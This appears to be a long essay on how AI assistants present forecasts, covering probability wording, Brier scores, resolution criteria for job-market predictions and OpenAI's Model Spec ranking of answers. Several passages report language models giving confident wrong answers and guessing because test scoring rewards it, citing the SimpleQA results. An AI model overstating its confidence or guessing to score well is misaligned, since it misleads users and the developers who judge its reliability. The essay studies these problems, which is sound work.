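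Weather forecasts also show that a number alone isn't enough. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on about 30% of days with such a forecast. Many people in the other cities thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Similarly, a user could take "a 30% chance of AI job losses" to mean that 30% of jobs will go. The sentence has to name the event, as in "There is about a 30% chance that your employer will cut staff in 2027."

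Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people see speakers who give more precise numbers as more confident. An assistant that writes "73.4%" is therefore likely to mislead readers about how confident it is. Writing "about 70%" avoids most of the problem.

Advisers also seem to lose little trust when they express uncertainty in numbers. In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving probabilities or ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, and most of the decrease came from verbal hedges. If OpenAI wants to sound trustworthy, a round percentage may work better than "I'm not sure".

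### How much precision is worth keeping

As proved earlier, rounding a believed probability b to q adds (q − b)² to the expected Brier score. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, stating them exactly gives an expected score of 1/6, or about 0.167. Sorting them into equal categories of width w and stating the midpoint of each worsens the score by w²/12 on average.

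| Rounding | Increase in Brier score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest 10 percentage points | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Seven equal categories | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| Three equal categories | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| Two categories ("probably" and "probably not") | 0.0208 | 12.5% |

Rounding to the nearest ten percent barely worsens the score here, while using only "probably" and "probably not" worsens it considerably. The loss is larger for rare events. A forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196 if the forecaster is right about the probability. With three categories, the forecaster has to say 16.7%, and the expected score more than doubles to 0.0411. The difference between 2% and 16.7% would matter to someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

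For *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them into categories that match common probability words, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with the set of seven terms recommended to US intelligence analysts. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, presumably because their finer distinctions contained real information. The losses did not depend on extreme probabilities or short horizons.

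These forecasters were people, and a model can be worse at fine distinctions. If the events it puts at 60% happen just as often as those it puts at 70%, merging the two loses no information. The third reason for the rule, that the model may be unable to support its numbers, has some basis, since models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated until someone corrects them.

That is a good argument for testing, correcting and rounding the numbers, but a weak one for replacing them with words. If a model has no good basis for "70%", it has no good basis for "likely" either, and the word makes the error harder to notice. A developer can check a thousand forecasts of 70% by counting how many came true, but to check a thousand uses of "I think", the developer first has to guess what probability the phrase stood for.

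The rule makes more sense for facts than for forecasts. If somebody asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra (97%)" is clutter, because the percentage only describes how reliable the model's memory is. In a forecast, the probability describes the world and is much of the answer. A person told that "there is a 70% chance that call-centre employment will fall" would learn little without the 70% that they couldn't have guessed. The Spec covers both cases under the same heading. A sensible default would be to use conversational hedges for facts and add a rounded probability to any forecast that someone might act on.

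### What stated confidence does to users

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the search engine's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Conversational hedges can therefore protect users, and first-person wording seems to matter.

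Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty without being prompted, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Participants relied heavily on answers that contained no marker of confidence. The researchers also found that the human ratings developers use for preference training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, so such training could easily teach a model to avoid hedging.

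In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

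This is the best evidence for OpenAI's approach, since words alone narrowed the gap. But the researchers chose the words to fit the model's confidence, and models do that poorly by themselves. The finding about length also matters for questions about next year. Five fluent paragraphs on AI and employment will probably persuade people more than two sentences, even if both rest on the same evidence.

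All three experiments used questions that already had answers, but Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested forecasting itself in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant followed a prompt based on superforecasters' methods. A second group's assistant was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

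Both of the stronger assistants improved people's accuracy, by 24 to 28% compared with the control group. Without one question that had an unusually large effect on the results, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. The improvement with the overconfident assistant is surprising. People may have discounted its exaggerated numbers and still learned something from the conversation, though with only six questions it is hard to be sure. The study also can't show how much the numbers themselves helped, because the control group's model was weaker and gave no probabilities. Nobody seems to have run the simplest test of this, which would give two groups the same forecasts from the same model, in words for one group and percentages for the other, and compare their decisions.

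### Formats for the question about jobs

Suppose an assistant forecasts that US call-centre employment will probably fall by about 3% during 2027, with an 80% chance that the change will be between a fall of 7% and a rise of 1%. (This and the other forecasts below are invented.) The assistant could express this forecast in several ways.

| Format | Answer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Call-centre employment will probably fall." | "Probably" could mean 55% or 95% |
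| A word with a number | "Call-centre employment will probably fall. I'd put the chance at about 85%." | No indication of how large the fall might be |
| A range | "I expect a fall of about 3%, with an 80% chance of something between a 7% fall and a 1% rise." | Harder to take in, and more than some people need |

The second and third answers have to agree. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, half the width of the range (4 points) equals 1.28 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 3.1 points. Zero is 3 points, or 0.96 standard deviations, above the central estimate, which gives an 83% chance of a fall. The assistant can reasonably round that to 85%. If it had said 60% and given the same range, at least one of the two answers would have been wrong. Casual users will rarely check this, but a developer can check it automatically.

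A range is much less useful without a probability. "Between 1 and 6%" could be a range that the assistant expects to contain the true figure nine times in ten, or just the two figures it found in a search. The Spec allows the assistant to give a range but discourages it from attaching a probability.

The 23-year-old choosing a course may only need the word and the number. The call-centre owner needs the range, because the budget depends on how many people will be on the payroll. The union researcher would get more from a table of several forecasts:

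| Event in the US in 2027 | Probability | Whose number |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre employment is lower in December than in January | 85% | The assistant's own |
| It is at least 5% lower | 25% | The assistant's own |
| Unemployment goes above 5% in at least one month | 30% | Prediction market price on 5 December 2026 |
| A recession begins | 35% | Average of a November survey of economists |

### Whose number it is

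Without the last column, readers would assume that all four probabilities had the same source. "There is a 30% chance of unemployment above 5%" could be the model's own estimate, a price it found on a prediction market, or something a columnist wrote in October. These deserve different amounts of trust, and a reader can check only those with a named source.

An assistant that quotes a market price should name the market and give the date, because the price may have moved by the time someone reads the answer. The price can also differ from the probability, especially a year ahead. Suppose traders believe an event has a 95% chance, the market pays no interest on their stakes, and they could earn 4% a year elsewhere. To them, a contract that pays $1 in a year is worth only 0.95/1.04, or about 91 cents, so they have no reason to push the price up to 95 cents. An assistant that converts the price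 straight into a percentage would understate the chance by up to four points.

When the assistant cites a survey, it should say who answered and what they were asked. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives and employees disagreed about AI's effect on jobs, so "people in business expect job losses" would be true only of the executives. The wording of the question can matter even more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116, even though the two events are closely related. The assistant should also give the survey's date, because both forecasts are now old enough to be poor ones.

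The assistant should give its own estimate in the first person, as in "I'd put it at 25%", because "the probability is 25%" sounds like an established fact. Some developers may dislike this phrasing because it makes the assistant sound as if it had opinions. If the estimate combines several inputs, the answer can include them: "The market price implies 30%. I'd go slightly lower, at 25%, because hiring has held up better than traders seem to expect." A reader who trusts markets more than chatbots can then use the 30%.

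### Why lists mislead

A request for "the top ten trends for 2027" can lead an assistant to write ten confident sentences. If each prediction has an 80% chance of coming true and the predictions are independent, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The most likely result is eight correct predictions, and there is a 68% chance of at least eight. For the whole list to have an 80% chance of being right, each prediction would need a probability of almost 98%.

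A reader who sees ten predictions that all use "will" is unlikely to expect two of them to fail. Giving a probability for each one only partly solves this, because readers still have to combine them to see what they imply for the whole list. The assistant can do that for them by saying, "I expect about eight of these ten to happen, and I don't know which two will fail." The expected total is still about eight even if the predictions depend on one another.

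Predictions about AI and jobs usually depend on one another. For example, there might be a 75% chance that companies keep adopting AI quickly, in which case each of the ten predictions has a 90% chance of being right, and a 25% chance that adoption stalls, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each prediction still has an overall probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%, but the number that turn out right varies more than it would if the predictions were independent.

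| Result | Independent predictions | Predictions that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 11% | 26% |
| Five or fewer right | 3% | 16% |

When the predictions in a list share a cause, a perfect list is more likely, but a very bad one is also about five times as likely. If someone is planning around the whole list, the most useful thing the assistant can add is the assumption that connects the items, for example, "Most of these depend on companies continuing to buy AI systems at the current pace. If they stop, I expect about half of the list to be wrong."

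Combining the ten predictions into a story makes matters worse. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference about the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. Those asked about the break alone gave it an average probability of 0.14%, while those asked about the break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave the combination 0.47%. The combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. An assistant that writes "companies will adopt agents, so call centres will shrink, so unemployment will rise" creates the same illusion, because the causal links make the story easier to believe even though each added event makes it less likely to come true as a whole.

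## Stating what would settle a prediction

Suppose an assistant answers the request about jobs with "There is a 60% chance that AI will raise unemployment next year." In January 2028, two people looking at the same statistics could still disagree about whether that happened. One might point to a higher unemployment rate, while the other attributes the increase to interest rates. Nobody can score the prediction without first deciding what event the 60% referred to.

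Resolution criteria settle this in advance. They have five parts:

- The event is what has to happen. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Here "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart.
- The threshold is how large a change has to be before it counts.
- The source is the publication that decides. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the writer wants to forecast what the source will report or the truth behind it. Anyone who wants the truth should name a second source in reserve.
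- The deadline is a calendar date instead of a phrase like "next year".
- The treatment of edge cases covers surprises, such as a source that stops publishing.

The clairvoyant test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to Philip Tetlock, is a quick check on the result. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries now usually fight without declaring war, so that person would have to ask what counts as war.

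### From a claim to a question

"AI will raise unemployment next year" fails the test on nearly every word, and each repair loses some of the meaning.

The claim doesn't specify a country. Choosing the US makes official monthly figures available but leaves out workers abroad who answer American customers' calls.

"Unemployment" usually means the official rate, the share of the labour force without a job and looking for one. People who stop looking no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate fell by a tenth of a point in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The rate also doesn't reflect pay cuts or most cuts in hours.

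A prediction about "next year" has to name a particular month before it can be settled. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists 3 December 2027 as the release date for November's jobs figure, the last to appear that year. A question about November alone would miss a rise that peaks in June and fades by autumn.

"Raise" needs a threshold because the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, so small changes may be noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* explains that the rise from 4.3% to 4.4% in September 2025 was not statistically significant. The unrounded change was 0.12 points, and it needed to be at least 0.21 to be significant. A change over twelve months has to be larger than that, but a threshold of 4.5%, half a point above the latest figure, should be enough. With that threshold, a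 rise of 0.3 points would count as a no, even though about half a million more people would be unemployed.

The last word to remove from the claim is "AI". The bureau does not publish the unemployment rate the country would have had without AI, so no official figure can settle the causal part of the claim.

Edge cases remain. The unemployment rate series has no figure for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the survey and nobody collected the data afterwards. Mutikani (2025), in *Delayed US employment, CPI reports are due this week, with many gaps*, calls it the first gap in the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* says the bureau would revise its January 2026 estimates in its database without reissuing the original news release. A question that doesn't specify the first published figure could therefore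 have two answers.

With those repairs, the claim becomes:

> Will the seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate for November 2027 be 4.5% or higher in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release for that month? If the bureau has not released a November rate by 31 January 2028, its December 2027 rate is used instead. If it has released neither by then, the question is void.

A clairvoyant could answer that immediately, but the question no longer mentions AI, and the answer would usually reveal little about AI's effect. In the simple model used earlier, the rate moves at random by a typical 0.1 points a month. With no effect from AI, the chance of a rise of at least half a point over twelve months is about 7%. If AI adds 0.2 points on top of the random changes, the chance is about 19%. Somebody who thought these two cases equally likely should become about 72% confident in the AI effect after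 a yes. A no is far more likely, and should lower their confidence only to about 47%.

### Recovering the meaning with several questions

Metaculus' guidelines recommend replacing a question that fails the clairvoyant test with several specific ones. For example, a writer can ask about the US's GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt instead of asking whether the US will decline as a world power. The same approach works for questions about jobs. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

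| Question about the US in November 2027 | What it recovers |
|---|---|
| Is the unemployment rate 4.5% or higher? | The headline claim, without its cause |
| Is the share of people aged 16 and over with a job below 58.8%, down from 59.3% a year earlier? | People who have stopped looking for work |
| Has unemployment risen more among new graduates than overall? | Slower hiring, which may come before layoffs |
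| Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI while rising in the least exposed? | Part of the cause, since most recessions would hurt both groups |
| Do more than 25% of firms report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey? | Whether AI has spread enough to explain much |

Each of these still needs its own criteria. The question about exposed occupations, for instance, has to name a published list of them.

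The two questions are more informative together. Suppose the pattern in the exposed occupations has a 60% chance of appearing if AI is raising unemployment and a 30% chance if it is not. If the questions are otherwise independent, a yes to both would raise confidence in an AI effect from 50% to 84%, compared with 72% for a high unemployment rate alone. That still wouldn't prove an AI effect, because a slump in the technology industry would also hit programmers, whose work is among the most exposed to AI.

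Metaculus has built a much larger set, the *Labor Automation Tournament*, with 93 questions on employment by occupation, wages, AI use and education, including the unemployment rate among new graduates in 2027. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters in the first round expected overall employment to fall by around 3% by 2035. They expected a 17.2% fall in the most exposed occupations and 4.6% growth in the least exposed, a difference that a single total would hide. For 2027, the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a median forecast of 1% growth in overall employment, which somebody could easily misread as a forecast that AI will change nothing.

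An assistant has room for perhaps three such questions, so it has to choose the most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way of choosing questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' minds, then estimated how informative each answer would be about that risk. By that standard, the overall unemployment rate, the figure most people would think of, is a weak first choice for a question about AI.

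### Careful criteria still fail

Metaculus has years of practice at writing criteria, yet it annulled 30 of the 327 questions (about 9%) in its spring 2026 FutureEval bot tournament. It doesn't give the reasons, so bad wording may not explain all of them. It annulled only one of the 100 questions that went to professional forecasters, because of an ambiguity, compared with 29 of the 227 that went only to bots. Metaculus chose the professionals' questions largely at random, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps ten professionals discussing a question for three days notice a flaw while someone can still fix it.

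Even a clearly worded question can be impossible to settle if data are missing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote 14,073 questions and other agents checked them for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could settle them. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. An expert examined 100 of these by hand and found three that nobody could settle. The government shutdown had interrupted the data series for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures required for the other two. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%.

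They also found it hard to confirm that something had not happened. Everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, but an obscure addition to a sanctions list is easy to miss. A forecast that "no large insurer will replace its whole claims team with AI in 2027" has the same problem. The criteria could count the forecast as correct unless a named newspaper or an insurer reports otherwise by a certain date.

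Ordinary words cause disputes too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on cultured meat that needed an arbiter because, by the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. A question can also resolve without dispute and still mislead people. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a Kalshi market whose criteria did not match its headline question. The mismatch cost many traders money.

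### Ten forecasts about AI in 2026

In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Its writer gave AI about an 80% chance of managing five of the tasks and about a 20% chance of managing the other five, which were harder. The writer graded the forecasts on 13 August with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Area | 80% task | Grade in August | 20% task | Grade in August |
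|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably reached | Make an excellent, much longer game | Not yet |
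| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to grade because it named a public event with an official problem set and a standard way of marking. Several AI systems settled it in July by getting perfect scores.

The birthday party prediction was harder to settle because it was about an ability rather than an event. An AI might be able to organise a party even if nobody has asked it to, or somebody might have had an AI organise one without publicising it. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without any public record, while Sol's was that it probably had not happened. The writer leaned towards Sol's answer, but added that AI might manage it if someone spent more on setup and computing than a children's party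 is worth. According to a footnote in January, precise forecasts would need a spending limit, which could be roughly what a person would charge for the task. "By 31 December 2026, a named newspaper will report a party that an AI organised for less than $200" would have been much easier to settle, though the result would also depend on whether the newspaper chose to cover such a party.

The forecast about the mathematics paper was hard to judge because of the word "write". By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking programs had verified. But several people doubted that an agent could explain the work well enough to produce the paper by itself. The forecaster had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the forecast "beaten in spirit", which is reasonable but doesn't match the forecast's wording.

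One task also changed between the two posts. In January, the AI had to match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2* after "some time" to learn the game. In August, it had to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. The AI was far below either standard, so the change didn't affect the grade, but it could have in a closer case.

Even the August post's grading vocabulary is confusing, because it calls a forecast "falsified" when AI has reached the milestone. That makes sense for the 20% tasks, which the writer expected AI to fail, but when AI manages an 80% task, the forecast has come true.

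With only ten forecasts, two unclear grades can largely determine the score. Suppose AI makes the four-minute video by the end of December, the visual novel counts as reached, and the other clear grades stay the same. The Brier score for all ten forecasts is then 0.04 if the party counts as a yes and the paper as a no, and 0.16 if those two grades are reversed. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% and 20% should expect 0.16, so the grader's reading of two sentences could make the same record look ordinary or remarkably good.

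### Whether to show users the criteria

The main reason to show criteria is that they let people check the prediction. Trying to write them also exposes predictions that are too vague to test. An assistant will struggle to say what would prove "AI will transform the workplace in 2027" wrong, so it should make the prediction more specific or drop it. Criteria can also reveal a misunderstanding immediately. If someone asks "Will I still have my job next December?" and the assistant says it is counting only the same job with the same employer, they can reply that they would be happy to move to another department.

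Stating what would settle a prediction makes the answer longer. The unemployment question above takes more than 50 words with its conditions included, and a list of ten predictions would need several hundred words of conditions. Longer answers can also make people more confident without being more accurate. Few users would check the predictions anyway. In Bosse and colleagues' study, a careful expert with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to settle one question.

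A more serious objection is that criteria encourage the assistant to answer an easier question. Someone who asks what AI will do to jobs gets a forecast of the unemployment rate, which looks more rigorous but may be less useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make a similar complaint about forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity's survival, where good short-term measures of the long-run outcome are hard to find. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments on questions that are hard to score objectively. An assistant can more simply answer the original question in words and say what the measurable version leaves out.

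The objection is a good reason not to let the criteria replace the answer, but the assistant should still include them. Without them, its 60% still refers to some particular outcome, but the user can't tell which one.

One plain sentence gives most of the benefit: "I'd count this as right if the official US unemployment rate for November 2027 is 4.5% or higher, though that could happen for reasons other than AI." Khoja uses this style in *AI and Its Consequences* for a forecast that AI will outperform expert human forecasters, where a lower Brier score than a well-regarded forecasting platform on a representative set of questions "would also count as YES". People could still argue about which questions are representative. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details up front and stating the intention, with a procedure for settling details later. Traders with money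 at stake need the details up front, but someone reading a chat answer usually needs only the intention, as long as the assistant can't reinterpret it after the outcome is known.

The assistant can then leave out the full criteria until the user asks for them or opens a "How would we know?" link. This suits the union researcher, who may want to track the forecasts through 2027, without burdening the 23-year-old choosing a course. But most people won't ask, so the one-sentence version still has to mention anything that would change their decision, such as the missing link to AI.

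A developer can also keep the criteria, probability and date in a record that the user doesn't see, so that software can grade the forecast later. This doesn't lengthen the answer, but it doesn't help the user either, and the record may not match what the assistant said. If the user reads "AI will probably push up unemployment" and the record contains only "4.5% or higher", the developer could report excellent accuracy on a claim the user never saw. Metaculus' checklist has a rule against this: the headline should not claim more or less than the criteria. An assistant can follow it by writing the criteria first and basing the visible sentence on them. Forecasts about a user's own job or marriage need more care. A record detailed enough to grade them would contain private information, so the developer should ask before keeping it.

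## Vague requests and the choice between declining, asking back and answering

Many requests about next year don't specify what to forecast, and an assistant has to settle that before it can write criteria for the forecast. Other requests are clear but ask about something close to random, or about something that the answer could make worse.

Considering how a clairvoyant who knows the whole future would respond helps to distinguish three kinds of difficult request. Asked "How will AI change jobs next year?", the clairvoyant would still need to know which jobs and what counts as a change, because the question is vague. The clairvoyant could immediately say whether a particular share will cost more in a year, but everyone else can do little better than a base rate. Even the clairvoyant might hesitate to tell a depositor whether a shaky bank will fail next month, because the answer could set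 off withdrawals that bring the bank down.

When a request is vague, the assistant can ask the user what they mean or choose an interpretation itself. For a nearly unpredictable outcome, it should give the base rate or a wide range and say that it can't do better. When a forecast could do harm, the assistant has to work out who would be harmed and whether wording the answer differently would prevent it. "Nobody can predict the future" is a poor reply in any of these situations because it doesn't clarify the question or give the person a base rate they could have used.

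Unpredictability is also a matter of degree. A typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on ForecastBench's index. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that someone would get this score by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a set of events that all happen and 31.1% to each of a set that all fail to happen. Such forecasts are far from perfect, but most people planning a budget would prefer them to a coin toss.

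### Four ways to handle vague words

| Response | What the assistant might write | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't predict how AI will affect jobs." | The user learns nothing |
| Ask first | "Which country and what kind of work do you mean?" | The user has to write again before getting anything |
| Assume and answer | "Assuming you mean the US as a whole, I expect..." | The assumption may be wrong |
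| Answer several readings | "The total number of jobs will barely change, but call centres will probably shrink." | A longer answer, partly irrelevant to any one reader |

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant given a vague request should do what it can and mention what information would improve the result, unless the task is too ambiguous or a wrong assumption would do too much harm. It should look for missing details in the conversation or on the web before asking for them. Instead of asking a trivial question, it can make an assumption that the user can correct.

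In one example from OpenAI's Spec, someone who asks for popular colleges in Rochester should get those in Rochester, New York, with an offer to cover a different Rochester. In another, someone who wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband should first get a few questions about him, since a generic card would be of little use even as a first draft. The request about AI and jobs resembles the one about Rochester, because a general answer is useful to many people and the user can correct a wrong guess in one more message. "Will I still have my job next December?" is closer to the request for a Valentine's card.

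A small calculation explains why answering first so often wins. Let π be the chance that the assistant's assumption is right, c the cost to the user of answering a question before getting anything, and k the cost of correcting a wrong assumption. Asking first costs c every time. Answering first costs k only when the assumption is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − π)k, and it is the better choice when

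(1 − π)k < c.

If there is a 60% chance that the person means the whole US economy, answering on that assumption is better than asking first, unless correcting the assistant takes the person more than 2.5 times as much effort as answering a clarifying question. In a chat, each usually takes one message.

A forecast based on a wrong guess about what the user meant can be hard to correct, because the first number people see influences their later estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. A call-centre owner in Leeds who reads a US figure first may still be influenced by it after getting the British one. Putting the assumption before the number, as in "Assuming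 you mean the US", at least lets the reader discard the figure as soon as they see it.

If the assistant does ask a question, it should ask the one whose answer could change the forecast most. In the earlier invented example, the chance of keeping a job ranged from 92% for employees in general to 70% for call-centre staff whose employer had just bought an AI agent, so asking "What do you do, and has your employer started using AI for it?" could change the forecast by 22 percentage points. The assistant can give the 92% figure in the same message. It shouldn't ask a question if the answer would change neither the forecast nor the user's decision.

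OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of its Model Spec leans further towards covering several readings. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. As Mowshowitz describes the new text, the model should address all the likely readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed. The model also gets several pages of guidance on using context such as past chats, preferably without drawing attention to it.

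Using remembered details about a person without mentioning them suits a recipe better than a forecast. If an assistant remembers that someone works in a call centre and answers only about call centres without saying so, the person may think the figure covers the whole economy. Adding "for call-centre staff" prevents this.

Some requests are precise but contain a doubtful premise, which a clarifying question won't fix. OpenAI's August 2026 update to its Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, "How many jobs will AI destroy next year?" assumes that the number is large enough to matter and leaves out any jobs that AI creates. A sensible answer would forecast the net change and point out that nobody publishes a reliable count of jobs lost to AI alone.

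### OpenAI's ranking of answers

The October 2025 Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone can't tell an assistant when to keep quiet, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the last. Suppose, purely as an example, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected values are:

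- hedged: 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.5
- confident: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2
- no answer: 0

Hedging is better than not answering when p is above 0.5/1.2, or about 42%. Answering confidently is better than hedging when 3p − 2 > 1.2p − 0.5, which means p is above 1.5/1.8, or about 83%.

| Chance of being right | Hedged answer | Confident answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.14 | −1.10 | No answer |
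| 50% | 0.10 | −0.50 | Hedge |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.10 | Hedge |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.70 | Be confident |

Higher stakes raise both thresholds. If somebody might invest their savings based on the answer, a hedged mistake could score −2 and a confident one −10. With those scores, the assistant should give no prediction when its confidence is below 74%, and should answer without a hedge only when its confidence is above 96%.

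The ranking has odd consequences for forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with the first set of values the assistant should never decline. In a primary with eight candidates, the favourite may have only a 30% chance, and then naming the favourite is worse than saying nothing. The most useful reply would list the leading candidates with their probabilities, but the ranking doesn't include that option.

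The deeper objection is that a 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event fails to happen. Scoring it as "hedged wrong" penalises an assistant for giving a calibrated forecast. The ranking also treats 55% and 80% alike, as hedged answers. Worse, it rewards exaggeration. With the example values, an assistant that puts an event at 84% does better by writing that it "will" happen, which is worth 0.52, than by hedging, which is worth 0.508. Under the Brier score, claiming certainty instead of stating 84% would raise the expected penalty from 0.134 to 0.16.

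OpenAI adds that the ranking should not discourage the assistant from expressing uncertainty. But the Spec counts predictions as a type of uncertainty, so the ranking seems to apply to forecasts too. The ranking works well for facts and trend statements, but a developer would do better to judge forecasts in the same reply with a proper scoring rule.

### Why models guess

The ranking puts giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but the tests that developers compete on usually don't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce plausible falsehoods partly because training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while one that says "I don't know" scores nothing. Over many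 questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes abstains.

Counting only correct answers can hide a large difference in errors, as OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models shows. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. By correct answers alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI complains that strict right-or-wrong scoring ranks such models by how often they guess. With the example values, and counting every answer as confident, o4-mini averages −1.26 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.30.

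Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored rather than rely on a few special tests for hallucination. One of their proposals is to state a confidence threshold t with each question, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

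Graders don't need to give credit for "I don't know" on a well-defined forecast, because a forecaster with no special knowledge can give the base rate, and the Brier score already penalizes claiming more confidence than the forecaster has. But if graders reward specific answers to vague requests and never reward clarifying questions, training can teach a model to guess what the user meant, just as it learns to guess birthdays it doesn't know when "I don't know" earns no credit.

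### A share, an election and a partner

A user who asks "Should I buy shares in this company?" wants advice as well as a forecast, and the answer depends on the user's savings and debts. Under the October 2025 Spec, the assistant should offer helpful information on financial, legal and medical matters without giving regulated advice, which in many countries only licensed professionals may give. It should keep disclaimers short and suggest a professional when appropriate. The assistant can still forecast the share price, but it has little to go on, since the price already reflects most of what traders know. In the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, language models added almost nothing to statistical forecasts of share prices.

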